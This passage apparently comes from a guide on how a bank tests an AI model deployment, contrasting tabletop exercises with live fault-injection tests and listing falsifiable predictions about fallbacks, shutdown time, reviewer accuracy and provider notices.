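Skryabina and colleagues report that English hospitals must hold a tabletop exercise every year but a major live exercise only every three years. The bank can sensibly run live exercises on its test copy more often than tabletops, repeating the staging run whenever a prompt or model changes and holding a tabletop once a year.

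### From a tabletop to a live test

The bank can also use the tabletop to decide what to test. The facilitator describes a fault and, before any discussion, asks each person to write down what would happen, how long it would take and who would act. Writing first keeps people from just agreeing with the most senior person. The group then discusses the differences and settles on predictions precise enough that a test could show them to be wrong.

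| Prediction from the tabletop | How to check it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The backup answers when the main model returns server errors | Staging run, then the limited live test | A second customer in the affected group sees an error message |
| The duty engineer can turn off the model within 15 minutes of an alarm | Game day | It takes longer, or the engineer needs someone else's permission |
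| Reviewers catch nine in ten wrong limits | Forty planted errors | They catch 32 or fewer |
| The provider would report an outage within an hour | Compare its past notices with the bank's logs | A past notice came later |

The threshold of 32 allows for chance variation. If reviewers caught 90% of wrong limits on average and each result were independent, they would catch 32 or fewer of 40 only about 4% of the time. Injecting a fault would not help test the last prediction, because the bank cannot make the provider's staff respond to an outage that exists only on the bank's side.

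Suppose the target for turning off the model is 15 minutes, but on the game day it takes 40 because the only person with the password is on leave. At the next tabletop, managers can decide who else should have the password and whether the target was realistic.

The bank should keep the written predictions so it can check how much injection adds to discussion. If the group made ten predictions and all held, the bank learned little from the injected faults that its staff did not already know. If four failed, the group had agreed on four wrong predictions that more discussion would probably not have corrected.
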